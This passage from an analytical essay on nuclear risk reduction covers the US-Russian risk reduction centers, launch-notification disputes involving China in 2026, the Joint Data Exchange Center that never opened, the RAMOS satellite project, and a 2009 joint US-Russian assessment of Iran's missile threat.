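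The table has no row for the 1988 agreement on launch notifications, the part of the system most relevant to false alarms. Its messages are probably counted in the New START figures, since the State Department lists missile launches among the subjects of New START notifications. If so, launch notices could be a small share of the traffic. Most of the other messages would concern matters such as bomber flights, inspections, and the production and destruction of weapons. These messages help each side track the other's arsenal but would rarely matter to a warning crew with a few minutes to decide.

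### Messages that no treaty required

The 1987 agreement also lets either side send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill. The best-known example dates from September 11, 2001. After the attacks on New York and Washington, US forces moved to a higher state of alert, which Russian intelligence could easily have noticed and misread. The military's own link to Moscow, at the Pentagon, was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage therefore used the risk reduction center to tell the Russians that the United States had gone to DEFCON 3, adding: "This is not directed at Russia". (DEFCON 3 is the middle of five alert levels. The State Department's own account wrongly calls it the highest.)

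The message was cheap talk in the sense used in the models, but Moscow had good reason to believe it. The attacks were on television around the world, and neither government wanted Russia to raise its alert level in response. Relations were fairly good, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day. The episode shows that a second channel can be valuable when the first one fails. It is weaker evidence of how such a message would work between governments that already suspected each other of planning an attack.

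In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that Washington had received a brief warning "through nuclear risk reduction channels" (Kyiv Independent, *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro*). The Kremlin's spokesman said that the warning was sent 30 minutes before launch and that Russia had no obligation to give one, because the missile was not intercontinental (TASS, *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*).

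Here the link carried a useful message between two governments on opposite sides of a war. The notice made it less likely that a ballistic missile rising from Russia would alarm American warning crews. But it also made the strike on Ukraine safer for Russia to carry out. A tool for preventing inadvertent nuclear war can make a deliberate conventional attack on a third country less risky for the attacker. On balance the warning was still better than silence, since Russia would quite possibly have fired anyway, and the United States had already told Ukraine and its allies that such a missile might be coming.

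### Have the centers made war less likely?

Gottemoeller, a former US arms negotiator, and Zhukov argue that the centers have been effective against miscalculation. They concede that message counts do not show a reduction in risk and that little public evidence links the centers to the absence of an accidental nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, with or without such centers, so there is no obvious way to tell what difference they have made.

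Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose judging the centers by whether their communication is predictable, reliable and timely. Researchers could, for instance, measure how quickly routine messages are translated and reach other agencies. This would be worth knowing, but it would mostly show how well the centers deliver messages. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov say, the effect on risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

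Blechman called the centers "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk" in the title of an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1988, the month they opened. Gottemoeller and Zhukov respond that the centers kept the core of the original plan, and they cite Blechman's own 1986 report with Krepon in support. But Blechman could have expected the technical work to take up most of the staff's time and still have thought that the doctrine talks and crisis work offered the larger benefits.

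Gottemoeller and Zhukov ask whether Russia's deliberate use of nuclear threats means that risk reduction as a whole has failed, citing Heather Williams's 2022 article in *The Hill*, "What We Got Wrong about Nuclear Risk Reduction". They answer that deliberate threats call for other tools. This is a fair defense of the centers, but in making it they also concede that the centers have little to offer against the danger that has worried many Western governments most since 2022. Coe and Vaynman's objection that openness can reveal too much applies less to launch notices than to most disclosures, because a rival's satellites would normally detect the launch anyway and the notice mainly reveals its timing.

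The false alarms described earlier suggest a more specific limit, which is that advance notice can prevent an alarm only when there is a real launch to announce. The Norwegian rocket was a real launch, but the alarms of 1979 and 1983 involved none. A center could still have passed on a denial, but a denial alone would not have been very convincing. When states reliably announce their launches, an unannounced one also looks more suspicious.

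Blechman's word "minimal" may be too harsh, since harmless launches are common and misreading a single one could be catastrophic. Still, the centers address only one cause of false alarms and do nothing about faulty sensors. Their main advantage is that they require so little of either government. Neither side has to reveal how its sensors work or trust the other's judgment, which probably helps explain why the link outlived the Soviet Union and has stayed open through the war in Ukraine.

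### After New START

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and tied its return to an end to US support for Ukraine's defense. The United States kept sending notifications until June, hoping that Russia would resume. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits in place, but Washington declined to hold talks under current conditions. Since the messages had largely stopped in mid-2023, the expiry probably made little difference to the daily traffic, but it removed the legal obligation that Russia could have resumed honoring.

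Launch notifications, the most important part of the system for preventing false alarms, have survived. The 1988 agreement that requires them is separate from New START, and both governments said in 2023 that they would keep to it. They were still doing so in August 2026, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), a commentary by a network of European research institutes. The agreement that created the centers also has no end date.

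The effects of the loss take longer to appear. Each side now has to estimate the other's forces from its own intelligence, without regular declarations to check against. In Fearon's terms, more of the information about the military balance is private again. The staff also get less practice because there is less routine traffic, although the regular line tests partly make up for that.

### The 2026 dispute over launch notices

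The newest argument about notification concerns China, which is outside the US–Russian system. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific. Taiwanese sources placed the impact about 300 kilometers east of Tonga. China had told several governments beforehand, including Australia, Japan and New Zealand, but a US official complained of getting only a few hours' notice and too little detail (AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026).

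On August 11 the United States and 40 other governments responded with a joint appeal at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by the Finnish Foreign Ministry, asks all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles or space rockets. The notice should include the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The statement also calls for clear warnings to pilots and sailors. The governments argue that these measures don't restrict any country's military development.

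They recommend the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 member countries that China has not joined, as one way to do this. The Code sets no clear deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets it covers, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, so the 41 governments were asking for more than it requires. Members have also been slow to follow it. Russia stopped giving voluntary notices for about two years because the United States and others were not giving theirs, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. The United States gave its first notice under the Code only in May 2010, for a space shuttle launch.

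China's ambassador called the appeal political. He said that China had given some notices voluntarily, that neither this practice nor the Code required it to give more, and that Washington's record on notification was itself open to criticism. *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that Washington really wanted to keep China's nuclear forces under US control. It cited analysts who saw the longer notice period as a way to probe military secrets.

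This objection is self-serving but not absurd. A day's warning could give a rival time to move ships and aircraft to where they can record the flight, and a few hours might not. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. But Russia has accepted a duty to notify the United States since 1988, which suggests that a state with a large arsenal can tolerate the exposure. China, whose arsenal is smaller and growing, may have more to hide. Even so, it already has a launch-notification agreement with Russia, so it cannot be objecting to advance notice as such.

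*US wants to conclude agreement with China on notification of ICBM launches* (Aliyeva, 2024) reports that a US defense official welcomed China's advance notice of its 2024 intercontinental missile test and said that the United States wanted a formal agreement on such notices. Without one, Beijing decides each time how much notice to give and whom to tell. The official noted that some countries in the region had received no notice of the test.

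Russia also rejected the appeal, but on different grounds. Its Foreign Ministry called the demands legally untenable and muddled, and accused the 41 governments of disrespect toward the conference, according to the Russian state outlet RT in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry also said that the appeal was not addressed to Russia, because Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States. Moscow thus defended the practice the 41 governments wanted to spread, but it apparently prefers a bilateral agreement with one rival to a general rule written by others.

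### Centers for all five recognized nuclear powers

One proposed remedy is to extend the centers to Britain, France and China, the three nuclear powers besides the United States and Russia that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, proposed that all five notify one another of missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the five begin with briefings on how existing notices work, including how negotiators agree on the formats, while working on a launch-notification agreement. Russia and China would explain their own arrangement, which the others could compare with the US–Russian one. A shared technical platform would come last. Eventually the centers might host the talks on nuclear doctrine that Nunn and Warner had wanted.

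Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect the main difficulty to be in Beijing, where officials are not used to routine messages going out without constant supervision from above. Such supervision would undercut much of the system's value, which depends on junior staff being able to send a notice without asking. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risk, China said that preventing crises should come before controlling them, and it accused unnamed states of provoking crises while calling for risk reduction. Gottemoeller and Zhukov see the emphasis on prevention as an opening, since that is what the centers are meant for. The accusation suggests that China may see American proposals of this kind as a way to make confrontation safer for the United States, and the Oreshnik case gives that suspicion some support.

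The three largest nuclear powers have now at least agreed to talk. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) and reported by Reuters in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). The declaration's last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

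The preamble to the 1987 agreement contains the same words about nuclear war, followed by seven articles and two technical protocols. By contrast, the Shenzhen declaration sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Recent experience is also discouraging. China did not follow up on its last nuclear arms control meeting with the United States, in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. More promisingly, Xi Jinping did not repeat before the summit China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

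The new dialogue could naturally start with launch notices. The United States and Russia already exchange them, as do Russia and China, so only the United States and China would need a new agreement.

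## Why did the US–Russian Joint Data Exchange Center never open?

Launch notices cannot help when a sensor falsely detects a missile. For such cases, the United States and Russia agreed to show each other what their warning satellites and radars had detected. They planned a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work in the same room around the clock. The two presidents endorsed the exchange in 1998 and signed a detailed plan in 2000 to open the center in 2001. Diplomats were still discussing it ten years later, and it never opened.

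### The 1998 agreement

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin signed the *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* in Moscow on September 2, 1998. According to the text in the Public Papers of the Presidents, they wanted above all to prevent a missile launch in response to a false warning.

Robert Bell, a Clinton adviser, had explained the plan to reporters the day before, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Robert Bell* (1998). Each side would process its own satellite and radar data at a national center, then pass the results to the other side continuously and almost in real time. A site with staff from both countries was still only a possibility. Bell stressed that the Russian system was under strain. A warning radar at Skrunda, in Latvia, had shut down the day before the briefing. He hoped the exchange would be working before Clinton left office in January 2001.

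When a reporter asked about the danger of an accidental Russian launch, Ted Warner of the Pentagon replied that it was already very low and that the agreement would make it lower still. The Arms Control Association called the agreement minor in the title *Moscow Summit Brings Two Minor Arms Control Agreements*. The security scholar John Steinbruner, in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, recalls that the two bureaucracies had done little preparation. Clinton was also facing impeachment, and many people thought Yeltsin's health and power were failing.

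### Three and a half weeks in Colorado

The first joint center opened in Colorado Springs instead of Moscow. Many older computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, and the Pentagon worried about what this would do to Russian warning systems. According to *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999), the permanent center could not be ready by the end of 1999, so Washington proposed a temporary one, and Russia agreed in February of that year. The talks broke down that spring, when NATO bombed Serbia during the Kosovo war. The two defense chiefs signed a statement of intent in September, according to *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (Government Executive, 1999).

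Eighteen Russian officers worked at Peterson Air Force Base from December 21, 1999 to January 16, 2000. (The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* counts nineteen.) The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They received data from the US warning command at nearby Cheyenne Mountain. If the data showed a launch, the officers would discuss it and report to Moscow by secure telephone. Russia contributed no electronic data, although its officers could pass on information by phone. Some analysts suspected that Moscow did not want the Americans to learn how badly its warning system had decayed.

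Shortly before New Year, the crews saw three Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya. The missiles flew less than 500 kilometers, so they were outside the center's remit. Steinbruner reports that the two sides got on very well and that the date change caused no major problems. The center therefore tested the procedures and equipment, but probably never had to convince anyone that an alarm was false.

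### What the Moscow center would have exchanged

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the plan for a permanent center on June 4, 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the center's address as 16 Tayninskaya Street, where Russia had offered a former kindergarten. The two countries would split the costs equally and each appoint a head with equal rights. The staff would be 16 Americans and 81 Russians, 50 of them guards. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) put the cost at $7 million.

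If an American satellite detected a launch, the US national center would process the reading, and within about a minute a report would appear on an American display at the joint center in Moscow. A Russian display beside it would show whatever Russia's own sensors had found, and the two Americans and two Russians on each shift would compare them. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, a reporter asked why the governments needed a building when they could send each other the data. An official replied that an officer with doubts could raise them at once with people he knew from daily work, who could then call their own headquarters and try to settle the matter within minutes.

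The reports had a fixed format:

| Item | Precision |
|---|---|
| Launch time | To the minute |
| Launch position | To the minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is just under 2 kilometers) |
| Missile type | General class, such as intercontinental or submarine-launched |
| Direction | To the degree |
| Estimated impact area | For the two sides to agree later |
| Estimated impact time | To the minute, if known |
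| Number | "Single" or "multiple" |

The format left out raw sensor data, margins of error and the source of each detection, so a Russian officer could not have told whether a report came from a satellite, a radar or both. Russia would have received roughly what the United States already gave its allies. According to Steinbruner, American officials sincerely regarded this as a major gesture, and he agrees that it was remarkable by historical standards.

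He doubts that it was enough. Without margins of error, Russian officers would have struggled to compare an American report with their own readings. They could have estimated a missile's target only very roughly from its reported position and direction, because at a range of 9,000 kilometers, a one-degree change in direction moves the landing point sideways by about 110 kilometers. The report would have included an American estimate of the impact area, but the two sides had not decided how exact it should be. "Multiple" could mean two missiles or two hundred. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, and this format would have hidden that number.

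The format was also poorly suited to false alarms, the situation the center was for. The two sides agreed to report launches, so if a Russian sensor raised a false alarm, the American display would stay empty. An attacker could produce the same empty display by sending nothing, so by itself it would have been worth little more than the bare denial in the earlier worked example. A continuous feed of raw images would have been much harder to fake, because it would have had to show the right clouds and sunlight at every moment.

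The center would have covered launches in phases, starting with the two countries' long-range missiles and space rockets and then adding their shorter-range missiles. The last phase would have added other countries' launches if they headed for American or Russian territory, or if one side thought the other might misread them. Reporters at the June briefing asked whether this covered a repeat of the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch, which Western governments had never seen as threatening. The official said that launches close to Russia's borders would generally qualify, but he did not say who would recognize that a harmless rocket might look dangerous to Moscow.

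### Why the building stayed empty

A condition in the memorandum that the presidents signed held up the center. The memorandum banned all construction, apart from design work, until an agreement on who would pay for any damage was in force. Either government could therefore block the center by refusing to agree. The two sides also put off the question of taxes and customs duties until they had designed the center.

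On December 16, 2000, the two foreign ministers signed a second memorandum, on launch notices. According to International Information Programs, it covered planned and completed launches of missiles and space rockets, satellites brought down from orbit, and space experiments that could disturb warning radars. Officers at the center could have checked a detected launch against a list of expected ones. But the system was to be based at the Moscow center, according to a Russian fact sheet in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), so the same dispute delayed it too.

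George W. Bush took office a month later and put the project under review. In May 2001, the fire at the Russian satellite control center showed how fragile Russia's system was. Bleek's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* reports that US officials hoped to settle the legal questions before Bush and Putin first met in June, but they did not. Russia wanted American contractors to pay import duties and taxes, and it refused to exempt them from liability. By the time of the summit, the lot on Tayninskaya Street was overgrown, and local teenagers reportedly drank there.

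Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official working on the project, attributed the delay to "diplomatic issues", according to Fox News, which also reported that US officials did not want to set a precedent on taxes and other matters that could cause trouble elsewhere. Jamison told a seminar in 2001 that the center could open for testing at the end of 2002 if diplomats solved these problems within two months.

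### The lawyers' meeting of June 2008

A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes the dispute in detail. Because Americans wrote it, it may make the American position sound more reasonable than it seemed to the Russians.

The United States wanted to reuse the liability terms from a 2006 agreement on disposing of weapons plutonium. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian delegation, objected that those terms suited nuclear materials, which the center would not have. He saw nothing unusual about the building site and thought insurance and Russian law could deal with car accidents. His American counterpart, John Arbogast, replied that a drunken visitor could destroy computers, someone could have an accident in the parking lot, or a design flaw could worsen the damage to nearby buildings in a terrorist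 attack.

Over the day they separated claims between governments from claims against companies. Bavykin provisionally accepted that neither government would sue the other, and he accepted a more limited waiver for American government staff. He would not extend this protection to American contractors. He said the Foreign Ministry could not defend immunity for companies before the Russian parliament.

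By this point the remaining disagreement was small. Both sides agreed that Russian subcontractors would be subject to Russian law, and Jamison, who was present, expected these subcontractors to supply the vast majority of the workers. The two sides were mainly arguing about protection for an American company managing the project.

The two sides did not settle the question of taxes, though it looked easier. A Russian colonel wanted the exemption to cover "necessary" equipment instead of "any" equipment, and to leave out contractors. A Pentagon lawyer pointed out that this could leave the United States paying more than half the cost, although the memorandum called for equal shares. The colonel said that taxation was the Finance Ministry's business and that no Russian delegation could travel to Washington in July. The Americans suggested meeting in Moscow in early August, when they might also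 discuss the site, since the Russians were now talking about a new one. Russia and Georgia went to war that August. The cable Washington sent on September 22 contains no mention of a further meeting.

### Revival and merger with missile defense

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the idea in July 2009. Their governments said that experts were "intensifying dialogue" on the center, which would become the basis for a wider system of launch notices. On June 24, 2010, the presidents promised to continue work on a "mechanism" for exchanging warning data. The original memorandum had a ten-year term, so it had expired twenty days earlier unless the governments had extended it.

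Clinton's officials had wanted to support a weak Russian warning system, but ten years later officials saw the exchange mostly as a step toward cooperation on missile defense, according to Collina in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*. Russia had offered in 2007 to share data from radars at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, and Armavir, in southern Russia, to watch Iranian missile tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggested linking such radars to the Moscow center and making the center part of the American missile shield in Europe.

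Medvedev went further and proposed a joint "sectoral" defense with NATO. The Russian military analyst Alexander Golts told The Moscow Times that Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its territory toward Europe, and NATO would shoot down those heading toward Russia. NATO's interceptors would not need to point at Russian missiles. Golts suspected the Kremlin might know that Washington could never accept this. NATO preferred two separate defense systems that exchanged information. At its Chicago summit in May 2012, it still hoped to set up two centers with Russia, one to combine missile data and one to plan operations. Russia wanted a legally binding promise that the shield would not be used against it, but NATO would not give one. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO suspended practical cooperation, and neither center opened.

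### Which explanation fits the dates?

Tax and liability law stopped construction in the early years. Officials gave this reason in 2001, and it appears again in the State Department cable from 2008. But the sums were small. Even a 20% tax on the entire $7 million would have come to $1.4 million. The fear of setting a precedent helps explain the American position, and Bavykin had to consider his parliament. Yet in the fall of 2006 the two governments had settled the same kind of dispute for the more contentious plutonium program. More than a year and a half later, their lawyers were still debating whether those terms could apply to the center.

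The dispute over missile defense poorly explains the center's early delays, because it was already serious in June 2000, when the presidents signed the memorandum anyway. Steinbruner thinks they turned to the center partly as a way around the impasse. The dispute directly threatened the project in April 2007, when two Russian officials said that the center's fate now depended on an American plan to put ten interceptors in Poland. If the interceptors were installed, they said, Moscow would not want to reveal sensitive information about its warning system. American officials were surprised, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, and still described the remaining issues as "relatively minor".

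Russia's later behavior only partly supports the warning. In June 2008 its lawyers accepted much of the American text, and Bavykin said it was important to get the center working soon. The center still did not open after Obama canceled the Polish plan in September 2009, though the replacement plan also put interceptors in Europe. Collina is about right that tax and liability came first and missile defense afterward. Missile defense is the better explanation after 2010, because by then the data exchange was one part of a much larger negotiation that failed.

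Weak demand in both governments would explain why they never overcame either obstacle. Warner had called the danger very low on the eve of the first agreement, and Steinbruner describes officials who treated the summit promise as a symbolic exercise. An American president who badly wanted the center could probably have accepted the contractors' tax bill, and a Russian one could have waived it. One flaw in this explanation is that almost any long delay can look like a lack of will. Both governments also kept returning to the project for over a decade, though they could have dropped it. They seem to have wanted the center, but not enough to give up a legal principle for it.

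### Why could the temporary center open?

The Colorado center is the best available comparison. It opened about ten months after Russia agreed to it, even though the Kosovo war had interrupted the talks and the two governments disagreed over Chechnya.

| | Colorado | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Site | US air base | Former kindergarten in need of renovation |
| Planned life | A few weeks | Ten years, with possible extensions |
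| Electronic data | American only | From both sides |
| Cost | $4.5 million | $7 million (planned) |
| Deadline | New Year 2000 | A target date that could slip |

The temporary US–Russian Y2K center in Colorado did not require anyone to import American equipment into Russia or decide which courts would hear a claim against an American builder there. Russia also did not have to reveal anything about its sensors. The Y2K center had to open before January 1, 2000, whereas the Moscow center had no such deadline and would be just as useful a year later.

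Because all these differences operated at once, the comparison cannot show which one mattered most. It does count against the idea that the two militaries were simply unable to work together. American officers were too optimistic in expecting the lessons of Colorado to carry over directly. The procedures and display formats would have carried over, but building on Russian soil raised new legal problems.

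Keeping the center in Colorado would have avoided those problems but made it less useful to Russia, because commanders in Moscow would have had to rely on a phone call from a few officers watching an American screen on an American base.

### Would it have worked in a crisis?

Steinbruner raises a more basic doubt about whether the center would have been safe if it had opened. He thinks it would have helped modestly in normal times, when it would have been easy to confirm that no attack was under way and to identify the launches that did occur. But he thinks the serious danger lies in a confrontation, and that even one as mild as the tension over Kosovo in 1999 would greatly raise the risk of a false alarm.

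Steinbruner argues that Russian nuclear forces were vulnerable to a first strike, perhaps even by ordinary aircraft, so Russia relied on being able to retaliate quickly. If American planes were operating near Russia, its commanders would have to judge within minutes whether a larger attack had begun. They would be looking at reports that the United States had filtered, without knowing what it had left out. A center that had seemed successful for years could fail just when people needed it. He compares such a center to a nuclear reactor with a known fault, which no regulator would license.

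The comparison with a reactor is only partly convincing, because a reactor creates the danger that its faults release, while the risk of a mistaken launch exists with or without a center. The center could make things worse only by misleading someone or encouraging dangerous reliance. For example, if an American report differed from a Russian radar reading because of rounding, an officer might take the difference for deception, which he could not easily rule out without margins of error. But Russian commanders who distrusted the reports might simply ignore them, which would leave Russia no worse off. A center that helped only in calm periods would still be worth having, since the 1995 alarm happened in one.

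Steinbruner would prefer both sides to share the raw output of their sensors and the algorithms they use to interpret it. Both would then learn of any launch at the same moment and with the same precision. They could still keep the internal workings of the sensors secret. The United States would lose much of its ability to surprise Russia with a first strike, which he thinks it should be glad to give up. He admits that neither government was likely to propose this.

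### The case for starting small

Both governments expected to improve the center over time, but in different ways. The Americans wanted to start with limited data on all agreed launches and make it more precise in cautious stages. At least some Russian experts preferred to start with very detailed data on one small area of common concern, such as Iran, and then expand it. They also wanted to bring in other countries early. General Vladimir Yakovlev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, said in June 2000 that all nuclear powers should eventually join, according to the Nautilus Institute (2000).

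The Russian approach was reasonable because the United States had no plans to fire missiles from Iran and therefore had little reason to lie about launches there. Russian officers could have compared detailed American reports with their own radar readings and learned how far to trust the reports. Russia's 2007 offer to share radar data on Iranian tests followed similar logic, with Russia as the source.

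The main objection is that detailed reports on Iranian launches would show Moscow what American satellites could do everywhere, since they work in much the same way over Iran as over Russia. Steinbruner thinks the United States could limit what Moscow learns by sending precise results without the raw data behind them. Some secrecy would still be lost, which he considers necessary for any real reassurance. He recommends trying a full exchange in a limited area alongside the original plan.

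A good record on Iran would not settle whether Russia could trust the United States in a crisis. The United States gives up little by being honest about a third country, and it might behave differently while attacking Russia. A small start would mainly have tested the technology and shown each side how the other's sensors tend to err. This would have been useful, because an officer who knows how large the usual discrepancies are is less likely to mistake one for a trick.

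### Repairing Russia's own satellites

Geoffrey Forden, the MIT researcher who helped reconstruct the alarms of 1983 and 1995, argued in a 2001 proposal for the Cato Institute that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning satellites instead of building the center, because Russian officers might not believe American data. He counted four false alerts over about twenty years. In three of them, leaders learned from reliable satellites that nobody was attacking. A Soviet satellite error caused the fourth, in 1983.

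In the crisis case of the earlier worked example, the chance of attack after an alarm was still 50% even with hard-to-fake data from a rival. If Russia instead had a second sensor of its own, as reliable as the first and subject to different errors, and it showed nothing, the chance would fall to about 9%. That sensor would miss a real attack only 1% of the time, and its data would not come from a rival with a motive to deceive Russia.

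The figure depends on the two sensors failing independently, and on Russia trusting satellites that an adversary had helped to repair. At the seminar where Jamison spoke, Hank Cooper of High Frontier, a missile-defense advocacy group, said the United States should help with the repairs only as part of a global defense system that it wanted to build. Russia objected fiercely to American missile defense, so on Cooper's terms the repair plan would have run into the same political dispute as the center.

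Although Forden objected to the Moscow center, he thought joint centers could help China, India and Pakistan, where an accidental nuclear explosion might look like an attack. The United States and Russia, which would have no part in the conflict, would supply the data. That answers his objection, provided all three countries regarded both suppliers as neutral.

### RAMOS, the joint satellites

RAMOS, the Russian-American Observation Satellites project, was a compromise between relying on American data and relying on Russian repairs. Two Russian-built satellites would fly together carrying instruments from both countries, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Memories of Project RAMOS (Russian American Observation Satellites) 1991* (2023), a history by one of the project's American scientists. They would observe clouds and other atmospheric features from two angles at once, in wavelengths from infrared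 to ultraviolet.

Infrared images from two angles fix an object's position in three dimensions, so analysts could track a rising missile precisely and estimate where its warhead would land as soon as its engines stopped. The second angle could also help with false alarms. Sunlight that glints off a cloud toward one satellite will usually miss another that views the cloud from a different direction, and a cloud does not climb like a missile. Steinbruner thought an integrated project of this kind would support the Moscow center better than direct aid to Russia. Both sides would know how the instruments worked, and neither would depend on the other's summary.

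RAMOS had similar trouble. Its launch slipped from 2005 to 2006 because Congress cut the budget and talks on an agreement between the two governments went slowly, according to Aviation Week's *RAMOS satellite launch delayed, DOD says*. In February 2004 the US Missile Defense Agency announced that it would cancel RAMOS and look for other projects to do with Russia, according to Aviation Week's *U.S., Russia exploring projects to replace RAMOS*. A year later the agency's budget request included no replacement, and Representative Curt Weldon told SpaceNews he was "not happy at all".

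RAMOS had cost $120 million before Washington ended it, about 17 times the planned cost of the Moscow center. Funding alone was therefore not enough to sustain such projects. RAMOS was also an experiment, and its two satellites could not have watched all the missile fields continuously. Even after a successful flight, the two governments would still have had to decide whether to build a full warning system together.

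### What Russia's newer satellites change

Russia's old early-warning satellites kept failing while the talks continued. Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, listed three in service in April 2010 and two by that September. New ground radars, including one at Armavir, closed some of the gaps in coverage. Russia launched the first of a new series of warning satellites, called Tundra, in November 2015 and had launched six by the end of 2022.

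Russia got through its weakest years without a joint center or American repairs, and no publicly known false alarm led to a crisis. This partly supports Podvig's view that Moscow never relied heavily on its satellites, though Russia may also have been lucky.

The United States originally argued that the center was needed because Russia's early-warning coverage was too poor for it to be sure it was not under attack. Better coverage has weakened that argument, but it does not guarantee fewer false alarms. The satellites that produced a false alarm from sunlight in 1983 were also new. The Tundra satellites reportedly look down on the earth instead of along its edge, which lets them watch the oceans where American submarines patrol. Their software therefore has to detect missiles against sunlit clouds, a problem the designers of the 1983 system had tried to avoid.

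Russia and the United States could still use each other's independent readings to check such an alarm. Russia would have more to contribute than it did in 1999, when it sent officers to Colorado but did not share its data, though it would also have newer technology to protect.

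## Can rival states agree on how serious a threat is?

In the late 2000s the United States and Russia were arguing about missiles that did not exist yet, while a data exchange covers only missiles that have been launched. The United States planned to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop a future Iranian attack. Russia doubted that Iran could mount one and suspected that the real target was Russia's own missiles. In 2009 scientists from the two countries, speaking only for themselves, tried to agree on how serious the Iranian threat was, and officials then tried as well.

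### How twelve experts wrote one report

The EastWest Institute, a private organization in New York, brought sixteen senior Americans and Russians together in Moscow in 2007. The Americans included James Jones, a retired Marine general. Anatoly Safonov, a representative of the Russian president, led the Russian side. According to the foreword to the institute's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, the group could not agree on what Iran intended. They decided to start with what Iran was technically able to do, and asked the institute to recruit scientists from both countries to work that out.

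Six Americans and six Russians took part in the joint threat assessment on Iran. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of nuclear weapons, led the American team, and Leonid Ryabikhin, of a Russian scientists' committee on arms control, led the Russian one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment On Iran* (2009) lists the other Americans: the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol, the former diplomat James Goodby, Siegfried Hecker of Stanford, and Philip Coyle, who had run weapons testing at the Pentagon.

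The teams used open sources, worked separately, and met four times. Holloway expected the writing to take three weeks, but it took five months because everyone had to agree on every word. He told the EastWest Institute that the Russians were reluctant to mention technology transfers from Russia to Iran, and that the Americans tended to think Iran was closer to a bomb than the Russians did.

### How the estimates held up

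In a report published on May 19, 2009, the Russian and U.S. experts concluded that Iran posed no intermediate-range or intercontinental missile threat, that none was imminent, and that it made no sense to go ahead with the Polish and Czech sites. Their estimates appear in the EastWest Institute's *Iran missile threat not seen in six years*, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran nuclear danger downplayed in reports* and Satellite Today's *New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM* (2009).

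| Estimate | Date it implied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missile carrying 1,000 kg over 2,000 km: six to eight years | 2015–2017 | Too slow; Iran flew a solid-fuel missile of this class the next day |
| Advanced intermediate-range or intercontinental missile, without outside help: at least 10 to 15 years | 2019–2024 or later | Held for intercontinental missiles, but policy may have helped |
| Simple nuclear device: one to three years after a decision to build it | None, without a known decision | Cannot be scored |
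| Nuclear warhead light enough for a missile: about six years after Iran expels inspectors from its enrichment plants | None before the war | Cannot be scored |
| Interceptors in Poland would not be a dependable defense | – | Cannot be scored; the United States never built them |

Iran tested the Sejjil missile on May 20, 2009. In *A Technical Analysis of the Sejjil Ballistic Missile*, Postol (2009) calculated that it could carry a one-ton warhead about 2,200 kilometers and expected Iran to have it in service within a few years. The panel had seen reports of such a missile but thought there was too little data to analyze it. Postol argued that the test did not change when Iran could pose a nuclear threat, since it would still need six or more years to build a small enough warhead. That is a fair point about the overall danger, but the panel's estimate for the missile was still wrong. The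 panel did better on liquid-fueled missiles, which it had studied in detail. Iran paraded one of about this class, the Khorramshahr, in September 2017.

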